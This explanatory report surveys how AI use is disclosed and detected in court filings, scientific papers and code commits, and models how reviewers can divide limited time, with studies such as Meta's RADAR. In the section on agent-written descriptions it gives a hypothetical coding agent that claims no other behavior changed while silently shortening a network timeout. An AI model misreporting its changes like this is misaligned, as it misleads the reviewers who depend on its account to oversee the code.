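The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database called AI Hallucination Cases. Collections like this show that false citations are a recurring problem in the courts, and websites that track Canadian decisions attribute the vast majority of them to people without lawyers, according to Mach's article on self-represented parties.

These counts can't show whether disclosure rules work. They include only errors that somebody noticed and a court or tribunal addressed, and they don't show how many AI-assisted filings were accurate. If a disclosure rule led to more citation checks, the count could rise even as judges missed fewer errors. AI use has also grown over the same period. By June 2026, 51.4% of respondents to a survey by Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project reported using AI to help with their cases, and the project suspects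 the true share is higher.

A wrong citation doesn't necessarily come from an AI. Courtready.ca, a company that sells legal research tools, searched nearly 2,500 Canadian Federal Court decisions from January 2025 to August 2026 and found that 38 of them, about 1.5%, paired a case name with the wrong citation number. *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* (Mach, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder told the court about the errors partly because he feared people would wrongly blame AI for innocent mistakes.

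Courtready's software compared the name of each cited case with its number, and staff then read the decisions involved. A court could run a similar comparison on every filing, whether or not the filer had declared AI use. With an index of California cases, the comparison would probably have caught the nonexistent cases in the *Lacey* brief. But it would have missed the invented quotation that Wilner noticed, because the brief attributed it to a real case.

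## Missing and false records

The Canadian Federal Court could only guess how many filings should have declared AI use. Researchers can better estimate AI use in scientific papers because language models favor certain words. When those words become more common across thousands of papers, researchers can use the size of the increase to estimate roughly how many papers were written with AI help, then compare that with how many disclose it.

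### 76 disclosures in 75,000 papers

He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in *PNAS* in early 2026. In January 2025, about 70% of these journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these policies, 3,556 let authors use AI if they disclosed it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. One of the two journals that didn't require disclosure explained that its editorial office could not consistently screen papers for AI.

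He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023 and found 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. For that quarter, they estimate that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it, which implies that AI helped write roughly 17% of papers (0.43% × 40).

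Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with AI policies. Since about 70% of all the journals had one, the policies don't seem to have made much difference. But He and Bu didn't know when each journal introduced its policy, so some papers may have come out before the policy did.

To estimate how many authors used AI, He and Bu took a method from Liang et al. (2025) that treats a large set of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing. For each word,

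observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

where α is the AI share. Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 6% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 2% of this year's abstracts, α is (2 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 20%. The real method uses every adjective in the abstracts at once and picks the α that makes the observed counts most likely. It gives an estimate for the whole group and can't identify any particular paper as AI-written.

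### How far to trust the estimate

A reader commenting on *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), a Times Higher Education news report about He and Bu's study, objected that the authors under suspicion may simply not have used AI. He and Bu had compared their estimate with three other measures. Two of these, a list of typical AI words and a count of words that had become unexpectedly common, followed the estimate very closely over time. But they also depend on word frequencies, so all three would be wrong in the same way if human authors had started to pick up the same vocabulary. The third measure, the online detector ZeroGPT, agreed less closely. Agreement over time shows only that the measures rose together, so the true level could be well above or below 17%.

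*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, provides better evidence on false alarms. They ran a different detector on manuscripts submitted to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). It flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, but only 40 (0.22%) of the 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. At the earlier rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. Human writing may have changed since then, but the false-alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times higher to account for all the abstracts flagged in 2024.

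The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. He and Bu had only 4,513 full-text papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents at most 19 disclosures. With so few, chance could have turned a true ratio of 30:1 or 60:1 into the reported 40:1. They also counted only disclosures about writing that appeared in the methods or acknowledgments, which would miss the statements that a few journals collect in a cover letter or submission form.

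Not all of the other 40 papers broke a rule. Many journals don't require authors to disclose help with grammar and spelling, and neither He and Bu's method nor the AACR's detector can distinguish text that an AI wrote from text that it only edited.

Newer studies suggest much wider use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of AI-associated words by the end of 2025. Kobak examined full texts, where AI help with any section can leave traces, and found that authors were about twice as likely to use AI for a paragraph of the discussion (68%) as for one in the methods (32%). The methods figure may matter more to reviewers, since a mistake in the methods can invalidate the results.

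*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance (2026)* reports that only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed AI use, or about one for every 66 that showed signs of it. The study used 392 papers that disclosed AI use as its examples of AI-assisted writing. If authors who disclose AI use tend to rely on it more than those who don't, the study's estimate of how many papers used AI is too low. Such estimates will also become harder to make as authors learn to avoid words typical of AI writing. The excess use of these words more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

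### What authors say when they submit

Journals that ask authors to disclose AI use at submission get more disclosures. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found disclosures in 1,431 (5.7%) of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024, just after the publisher made disclosure compulsory.

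AlFayyad and colleagues compare this with surveys in which 50–76% of researchers said they used AI in their research, and conclude that authors may be underreporting. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because someone who used a chatbot on one project last year counts as a user in a survey but may have nothing to disclose in this year's paper. Of those who disclosed AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing. Authors disclosed using it to collect or analyze data in only 44 manuscripts, and to write code in only 15, although a reviewer would have more reason to check those uses than polished prose.

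The AACR also requires disclosure. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) cites a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of AACR authors had disclosed using AI to prepare their manuscripts. If that figure covers only authors whose manuscripts were flagged, then more than 2,000 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged for 2024 came from authors who did not disclose AI use.

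The highest disclosure rate comes from mathematics. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers all 152 new preprints posted in two areas of mathematics during one week in September 2026. Of these, 53 (35%) disclosed using AI for the mathematics itself, and eight disclosed using it only for other tasks such as language or figures. Six stated that the authors had used no AI, and 85 (56%) had no statement. The sample is small, and mathematicians had been discussing AI intensely at the time. Even so, authors in some fields are evidently willing to disclose substantial AI help.

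De Bie also emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement, or for comment on the one they had written. He had received 33 replies by the time he wrote, and several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision.

### Unsigned AI work in code

Student projects show how much a count of formal tags can miss. In *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied 203 repositories from three years of a device-design course at Cornell Tech that allowed AI but required students to disclose any use of it. In the more active repositories, the share that named an AI tool in a README, the file that introduces a project, rose from 0% in 2022 to 36% in 2023 and 66% in 2025, but the share that credited a tool with a specific piece of work reached only 42%.

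The search method may explain part of the gap between 66% and 42%. Parreira and colleagues looked for names such as Llama and Whisper (a speech-recognition model), but many students in 2025 were building AI into their devices. A README might mention Whisper because the device uses it to recognize speech, even if the student had no AI help to disclose.

Students who used AI without naming it don't appear in either figure. Earlier interviews with groups from the 2023 class found that every group had used generative AI, mostly beyond what they disclosed. The researchers also found no co-author trailers from coding agents in the 23,065 student commits, so counting those trailers would have shown no AI use.

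Software might be able to identify an agent's commits even without a trailer. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source projects. They removed the signatures from commits signed by any of five coding agents, then trained detectors to tell these commits from unsigned ones. They tested the detectors only on projects left out of the training.

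The best detector gave a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one 86% of the time. That sounds useful, but agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones. At the threshold the researchers chose, 1,000 typical commits would divide like this:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
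|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by an agent | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Unsigned, counted as human | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

Two out of three of the detector's flags are wrong, and it misses half of the agents' commits. Some of the 59 apparent false alarms may be AI work that nobody signed, so the detector could be a little more accurate than it looks.

Most of the evidence that an agent wrote a commit comes from the commit message. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. Given one commit of each kind, a detector that saw only the code ranked them correctly 72% of the time. Among commits of similar size with messages of similar length, the main detector, which uses features such as message length, was right about Claude Code only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer who turns off the signature could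 also ask for shorter messages, which would remove the best remaining clue.

The detectors did worse on agents they had not seen in training. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the main detector's ranking score fell to 70%, and at its preset threshold it caught only one in 200 of Claude Code's commits. A detector that relies on particular words had done best on familiar agents, but its score fell to 52%. A detector trained in June 2025 also got worse, ranking Copilot's commits correctly 83% of the time in July 2025 but only 61% in May 2026, possibly because fewer of them contained the standard text that Copilot's workflow used to add.

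Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help maintainers decide what to review first, but anyone who needs to know which commits an agent wrote should require disclosure. One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether an agent wrote the code. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines across 95 files, judging it likely AI-generated. The contributor had said that AI tools only helped with autocompletion, and none of the commits had an agent's signature. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the public evidence doesn't show who was right.

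### Why AI use goes unrecorded

In a survey of more than 2,600 researchers, Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) found that 74% were unclear about what to disclose. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals want to know if AI helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not if it checked grammar and spelling. An author who asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph's grammar may get back several rewritten sentences, and could reasonably put that in either category.

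Others have no record to consult when they disclose their AI use. Only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford survey kept one as they worked. A paper can take a year or more, and an author who fills in the disclosure on the last day has to remember which paragraphs, searches and scripts involved an AI. Open-source contributors usually work on a shorter timescale, but Levin found that many did not know about the Linux kernel's tag.

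Some people leave AI use out on purpose. In the Oxford survey, 44% worried that others would think less of their work if they disclosed AI use, and experiments on trust partly support that fear. One respondent, who was also confused about the rules, said, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable". *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career researchers admitted having used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. The true share could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit this even in a survey.

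A disclosure can also be incomplete. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), an editor at an astronomy journal, reports that authors who declare AI use tend to understate how much they used it. This is one editor's impression, but Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of the journal authors surveyed by Oxford University Press did not acknowledge the extent of their use.

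Finally, the tools may leave no mark. Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. VS Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so the number of trailers could change even if people worked the same way. In the Cornell course, every student's 2025 repository came with instruction files for AI tools and ready-made Copilot chat modes. Parreira and colleagues argue that disclosure rules assume a distinct moment when someone chooses to use AI, and that students who work with it continuously may not notice such a moment.

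Each of these causes needs a different remedy. Asking every author directly about AI use helps those who forgot or did not know the rule. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an explicit AI statement in every published paper. It adds that using AI should carry no penalty, which is meant to reassure authors who fear one. Whether it does will depend on how reviewers behave, and an editor can't promise much on their behalf.

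### Descriptions that the agent writes

When an agent writes its own commit message or pull request description, the contributor can't forget to write it. These descriptions are usually detailed, as Claude Code's 73-word messages suggest, but a longer description has more claims that could be wrong.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that crashes when it opens an empty file. The agent writes in its description, "Fixes the crash, adds two tests, and leaves all other behavior unchanged. All tests pass." The diff contains the fix and the tests, but the agent has also edited a configuration file to cut a network timeout from 30 seconds to 5.

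A reviewer can check the first sentence against the diff. If the tests were missing, anyone looking for them would soon notice. The changed timeout is easier to miss because the description gives the reviewer no reason to open the configuration file, and the phrase "leaves all other behavior unchanged" discourages them from opening it. Reading the list of changed files before the description would help.

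A diff can't show whether the tests passed, but many projects run them automatically on every pull request, so the reviewer can rely on that result instead of the agent's statement that they passed. No automatic check can confirm a claim such as "the author reviewed this change", and if an agent wrote it, the author may not know it is there.

A description from the agent that wrote the code is also weak evidence that the code does what the developer wanted. If the agent misread the request, its description will probably repeat the mistake and so match the code. Agent-drafted checklists such as ACORN have the same problem. The reviewer needs to compare both the code and the description with the original request.

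### What a missing label tells a reviewer

Suppose AI wrote 60 of 100 items waiting for review, and 18 of those 60 (30%) are labelled as AI-written. AI then wrote 42 of the 82 unlabelled items, or 51%. A reviewer who assumes a person wrote each unlabelled item will be wrong about half the time.

In general, if AI wrote a share *p* of the items and a share *d* of those have a label, the share of unlabelled items that AI wrote is

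*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

as long as no human work has a label by mistake. With *p* at 60%, the results are:

| AI-written items with a label | Labelled items | Unlabelled items | AI-written among the unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| 30% | 18 | 82 | 42 (51%) |
| 60% | 36 | 64 | 24 (38%) |
| 90% | 54 | 46 | 6 (13%) |

If 30% of AI-assisted work is labelled, a missing label lowers the chance of AI involvement only from 60% to 51%, so it shouldn't change how anyone reviews. If 90% is labelled, a missing label is fairly informative, although AI still contributed to about one unlabelled item in eight. In the astronomy study, disclosure was so rare that a missing statement meant almost nothing. If about 53% of papers had AI help and one in 66 of those disclosed it, about 53% of the papers without a statement also had AI help.

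Mistakenly labelling human work as AI work, as VS Code did, makes both the labelled and unlabelled groups less informative. If 4 of the 40 human-written items also get an AI label, 18% of the 22 labels are false, and AI wrote 54% of the 78 unlabelled items.

De Bie asks authors who used no AI to say so, which would let readers distinguish them from authors who forgot or chose not to answer. In his sample, six papers had such a statement and 85 had none, so a reader who treated all 91 as human work would have no statement to support that for most of them. Linebender's maintainers discourage these statements because nobody can verify them. But an editor can later act on a false statement as a lie, while a missing one could be an oversight, so some authors who would stay silent about using AI may hesitate to deny it in writing.

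The formula also doesn't show whose work is missing labels. Suppose careful contributors submitted 30 of the 60 AI-written items and labelled half of them, while careless contributors submitted the other 30 and labelled only 10%. That again makes 18 labels, or 30%, but 15 of them are on the careful contributors' work, and 27 of the 42 unlabelled AI items come from the careless contributors. A reviewer who closely examined only the labelled items would give most of the extra scrutiny to the careful contributors, who need it less.

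## Turning a record into review effort

Even with complete and correct labels, a reviewer who has one hour to check several items must decide how to divide it. Spending more of the hour on AI-written items makes sense only if they contain more defects than the others, or more harmful ones. A small model shows how large the difference must be to justify doing so.

### Dividing an hour

Each item has a probability *p* of containing a defect, and missing that defect would cause a loss *L*. If the reviewer spends *t* minutes on the item, the chance of missing an existing defect is *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, where *k* measures how quickly the reviewer finds defects. At *k* = 0.1 per minute, a reviewer would miss 37% of defects after 10 minutes, 14% after 20 and 5% after 30, so the reviewer would find fewer defects in each minute than in the one before.

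The expected loss from an item is *pLe*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, and the reviewer wants the smallest total across all items for a fixed total time. One more minute on an item lowers its expected loss at a rate of *kpLe*<sup>−*kt*</sup>. If that rate were higher for one item than for another, the reviewer could do better by moving a minute to it. At the best split, the rate is therefore the same for every item that gets any time. Calling this common rate λ and solving for *t* gives

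*t* = (1/*k*) ln(*kpL*/λ)

If the result is negative, the item gets no time, because even its first minute would achieve less than the last minute spent elsewhere. The reviewer chooses λ so that the minutes add up to the total time available, and more time means a lower λ.

This applies the classical theory of search effort, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed from his work for the US Navy in the Second World War. He studied how to divide a limited search among areas of sea that might contain a submarine, and used the same exponential formula for the chance of missing it.

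Here are two illustrations with invented numbers. In both, the reviewer has 60 minutes for two items and *k* is 0.1.

| How the items differ | Item A | Item B | Best time on A | Best time on B | Expected loss compared with 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect probability only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 24.5 minutes | 35.5 minutes | 13% lower |
| Stakes only | 1 | 20 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 57% lower |

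In the first case, item B gets (1/*k*) ln 3 more minutes than item A, or about 11. In the second, it gets (1/*k*) ln 20 more, or about 30. Only the product *pL* matters, so doubling either an item's probability or its stakes gives it about 7 more minutes relative to another item. If the reviewer in the second case had only 20 minutes, item B should get all of them.

Changes usually differ much more in how much harm a defect would do than in how likely they are to have one. If an ordinary change has a 10% chance of a defect, no label can raise that estimate more than tenfold, because a probability can't exceed 100%. But a fault in payment code can easily do thousands of times as much harm as a typo in a help page. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote the changes can still get most of the benefit by sorting them by how much harm a defect would do.

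Acting on a difference that doesn't exist makes the review worse. Suppose the reviewer in the first case spends 24.5 minutes on one item and 35.5 on the other because of an AI label, but the two are equally likely to have a defect. The expected loss is then 15% higher than with an even split, so a mistaken belief raises the loss about as much as a correct one lowers it.

The model leaves out a lot. It uses one value of *k* for everything, although a reviewer finds defects more slowly in a long change or in unfamiliar code. For a defect the reviewer can't recognize, *k* is close to zero and extra minutes achieve almost nothing, so a test or a different reviewer would be a better use of resources. Nobody knows *p* or *L* precisely. The model is more useful for comparing kinds of information than for deciding how many minutes a review should take.

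### When most work has the label

A label can help only if it separates some items from others. If an accurate yes-or-no label applies to a share *q* of the items, it carries on average

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits of information about whether AI was involved. That is 1 bit when half the work is AI-written and 0.29 bits when 95% is.

The benefit to the reviewer also shrinks. If every item gets some time, the ratio of the loss under the best split to the loss under an even split equals the geometric mean of the items' *pL* values divided by their ordinary mean. For probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, this is √0.03/0.2, or 0.87, which corresponds to the 13% saving in the first illustration. The table below applies the formula to larger batches, assuming AI-written items have a defect 30% of the time and human-written ones 10%, with equal stakes and an average of 30 minutes per item.

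| Share of items with an AI label | Information about AI involvement | Reduction in expected loss from using the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 13% |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 7% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 4% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 2% |

De Icaza's estimate for SwiftTerm corresponds to the 80% row. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that has reached the 90% row. The company labels pull requests "created-by-ai" when it attributes them to AI, and the labelled share rose from almost none to about 90% by April 2026. A reviewer there who spent extra time on every labelled pull request would be spending it on nearly every pull request.

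The bits in the table measure information about authorship. The label carries much less information about defects, which are what the reviewer is looking for. Even in the 50% row, where AI triples the defect rate, the label provides only about 0.05 bits on whether an item has a defect, because most AI-written items are sound and some human-written ones have defects.

A more detailed record can still separate items when AI has worked on all of them. Take the paper on free school breakfasts, for which an agent dropped 12 schools from the data, ran the analysis and drafted most of the text. An "AI-assisted" label covers the whole paper, so it gives a reviewer with an hour no reason to prefer one part to another. The record of decisions and checks does. With invented values for *p* and *L*, it might lead to this split:

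| Part of the paper | What the record shows | *p* | *L* | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped schools | Agent's choice, which nobody reviewed | 0.3 | 10 | 32 minutes |
| Table 2 | Researcher recalculated it | 0.05 | 10 | 14 minutes |
| References | Nobody checked them | 0.5 | 1 | 14 minutes |

The expected loss is 32% lower than with 20 minutes for each part. Most of the gain comes from knowing that nobody had reviewed a choice that could reverse the paper's finding. Knowing this would be just as useful if a research assistant had dropped the schools.

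### Defect rates in AI-written code

The tables are based on the assumption that AI triples the defect rate, which the largest study of defects in AI-written commits can't confirm or refute. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects that carried a visible trace of one of five coding assistants. They ran static analysis, which inspects code without executing it, on the files before and after each commit, and counted the problems that appeared on changed lines.

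| Type of problem | Number introduced | Share of all problems | Share of commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells, which make code harder to maintain | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness problems, which can make it fail | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security problems | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |

Overall, 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem. The AI-written commits fixed slightly more existing code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

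These figures have no human baseline. Liu and colleagues decided against one because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a set of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI work. That is a sensible reason, but without a baseline, 9.1% could be higher or lower than the rate for people doing the same tasks. A reviewer therefore can't use it to decide whether a labelled change deserves more time than an unlabelled one.

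The study is more informative about what to look for. Over 80% of the correctness problems were references to a variable or other name that the code never defined. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin passed on a variable called `cache` that wasn't defined at that point in the program, and the mistake stayed in the code for 42 days. Static analysis finds such mistakes in seconds, so if a project runs it on every pull request, reviewers can spend their time on faults that software misses. Static analysis also raises false alarms: two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 reported problems by hand and found that about one in seven was not real.

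The rate differed between assistants, from 7.5% of commits for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. If the tool caused this difference, its name would be worth recording. In the model, a reviewer with equal numbers of changes from Copilot and Gemini could use it to cut expected loss by about 6%. But Liu and colleagues caution that people may use the assistants for different kinds of work. Brown similarly suspected that the kernel's maintainers were seeing differences between users.

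### Comparisons with human work

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared how often 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects, were associated with commits that introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

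He and colleagues found that in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-labelled pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. They call the result suggestive, since they had no data on which files each fix changed and couldn't link fixes to the original changes.

Neither comparison found a defect rate close to triple. But both measured defects after review, and a reviewer needs to know the probability of a defect before review. If maintainers examined agents' pull requests more closely and rejected more of the faulty ones, the merged changes could be equally sound even though agents' submissions had more defects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that developers mostly use agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks, on which anyone would make fewer mistakes. Their human group consisted of pull requests without a known trace of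 an agent, so it probably included some unlabelled AI work, which would make the two groups look more alike.

The method used to find AI-written code can also affect the results. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace. A search only for commits by the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of the 850,157 commits they attributed to Claude Code. They found that agents that open pull requests, such as Codex, appeared mostly to build new features, while agents that leave traces in commits, such as Claude Code, appeared mostly to do maintenance. Liu and colleagues searched commits, and almost two-thirds of the agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected came from Codex. The two studies' defect rates may therefore reflect different kinds of work as well as different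 ways of measuring defects.

### Rejections of security changes

A missed security defect can do a lot of damage, and AI authorship seems at first to matter a great deal in security work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those that had closed, compared with 79.2% of security-related pull requests by people in the same projects.

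But rejection is a poor measure of defects. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests of all kinds. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. The gap in security changes could therefore reflect worse code, stricter maintainers or contributors who abandoned their agents' work.

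Size may explain part of it. Agents' security changes touched twice as many files on average as their other changes and had much longer descriptions. Siddiq and colleagues divided the agents' pull requests into three groups by description length. In the two groups with shorter descriptions, maintainers merged security changes about as often as other changes. A clear gap appeared only in the group with the longest descriptions, where maintainers merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of other changes. But Siddiq and colleagues did not compare agents with people at equal sizes, and description length is only a rough guide to how much code changed.

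They also trained models to predict which of the agents' security changes maintainers would reject. In their main model, the length of a change's description contributed more than which agent wrote it, and much more than security terms such as "password". In a simpler model, the agent's identity ranked second and description length ranked near the bottom. Neither ranking deserves much confidence, because the two models were right 58% and 61% of the time, while guessing "merged" every time would have been right for 62% of the test cases.

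Two other studies predict how much effort reviewers will spend. According to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), diff size and file count give some indication, but the number of comments and the time to merge depend heavily on who is available and how the team works. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the size of an agent's change is related to the number of reviews and comments it attracts. A change can attract many comments without being faulty, so neither result shows where the defects are.

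None of these studies models defects using the AI's share, the size of the change, the files it touches and its test results together. Such a model would show whether an AI label helps predict defects beyond what a reviewer can already see. Some of the label's apparent value may come from the size of the change, which is visible without a label. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-labelled pull request had 66 changed lines and the median unlabelled one had 41.

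Reviewers in large projects may also need to set aside time for code outside the change, whoever wrote it. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analyzed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that at least 6.5% referred to existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. The odds of such a comment rose by about a third for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern.

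### Review by predicted risk at Meta

Meta already uses predicted risk to decide which code changes need a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR, approves some changes without human review and sends the rest to people (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Meta built RADAR because agents had helped developers produce more code than reviewers could read promptly.

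RADAR centers on a risk score, a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Minor defects rarely cause incidents, so the score reflects both *p* and *L*. Meta tunes it to catch as many harmful changes as possible while flagging a fixed share of all changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A score that achieved this would separate changes by risk far better than any AI label in the studies above. A flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, and in the expected-loss model, a reviewer who used the score could cut expected loss by about 42%.

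RADAR also uses authorship, but in more detail than a yes-or-no label would allow. It first separates changes by people from changes by automated tools, then sets a different limit for each source:

| Source of the change | Changes that can qualify under the usual settings | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always makes the same specified edit | All | Engineers have approved the script |
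| AI agent on an approved task with a strong record | Safest 50% | No incidents and few reverts in the past 60 days, and a daily limit |
| Other approved AI tools | Safest 20% | The tool has a record of safe changes |
| Person | Safest 5% | The author has a suitable role, and the change avoids restricted files |

A language model then reads every change except those from fixed scripts. RADAR approves a change only if the model finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. For a person's change, this first approval only postpones human review until after the merge. The change must pass stricter tests before RADAR waives the review.

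Under these limits, an agent's change can qualify more easily than a person's, which is the reverse of what many disclosure rules would suggest. Meta allows this because it knows the agent's task and how earlier changes of the same kind turned out. If two agents make the same kind of edit and one has had several changes reverted, RADAR blocks only that agent. A line such as "Assisted-by: LLM" would not give a reviewer the task or the track record.

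RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. After Meta raised one limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%, though Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate. They also report that changes spent 35% less time in review and that the median time to close fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

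The low incident rate is mostly to be expected, because Meta chose safe changes for RADAR. The rate is good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes, which is what reviewers with limited time need to do. But since nobody randomly assigned similar changes to automated and human review, it is only weak evidence that automated review is as good. Adams and colleagues also don't show that reviewers used the time they saved to review riskier changes.

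Meta first developed the risk score to let low-risk changes go in during code freezes, when a company otherwise blocks all changes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large technology company, possibly Meta itself, that used to freeze code during important sales periods and now manages changes by their risk. An open-source project has no comparable history of incidents to train a model on. Its maintainers could still sort changes roughly by risk, for example by always reading changes to login or payment code closely and spending less time on small documentation fixes.

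### Asking for detail where errors cost most

The same reasoning applies to what journals and projects ask contributors to disclose. A detailed disclosure takes time to write and to read, and most of that time is wasted if the AI only corrected the grammar. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) calls a yes-or-no declaration "almost certainly inadequate" because it doesn't distinguish a researcher who used AI to polish their English from one who used it to generate the statistical analysis. It recommends disclosure by stage, with separate entries for literature review, data analysis, code and drafting.

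A journal could go further and require fuller disclosure only where AI was used in the methods or analysis. To draw that line, it could use the list of research tasks in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026). The list puts designing experiments under research design, and writing analysis code or finding patterns in data under data analysis. Editing, translation and formatting references come under writing.

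Authors who used AI only for writing would add one sentence. The others would also report which choices the AI made, what a person checked and what they compared it with. For the school breakfast paper, this longer form should reveal the 12 dropped schools. At current rates of disclosure, few authors would have to complete the longer form. Of the 1,431 manuscripts at the BMJ Group's journals whose authors disclosed AI use, at most 59, or about 4%, involved AI in data work or coding.

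The line between writing help and analysis would sometimes fall in the wrong place. An AI that translates a methods section can change the description of what the researchers did, yet the invented references at Agents4Science would also count as a writing problem. Journals can use software to check whether references exist, so they don't need a longer form for that. A bigger problem is that authors could avoid the extra work by describing an analysis as help with writing. Editors could discourage this by requiring the same account of checks for every analysis, including those that authors say they did without AI.

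## How AI labels change reviewers' attention and judgement

An AI label might lead a reviewer to spend longer on the labelled code, judge the code or its author more harshly, or find more of the defects. Spending longer or judging more harshly doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will find more defects. A reviewer can read a function twice and miss the same mistake both times, or reject a sound change out of distrust.

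In public projects, labelled and unlabelled changes differ in many ways besides the label. Experimenters isolate the label's effect by showing people the same code with different labels.

### Longer looks at labelled code

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. Reviewers had up to ten minutes for each file. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in it and labelled some passages as the output of CodeForgeAI, a fictitious tool. They rotated the labels among reviewers, so each of seven passages, 2 to 25 lines long, was labelled for some reviewers and unlabelled for others.

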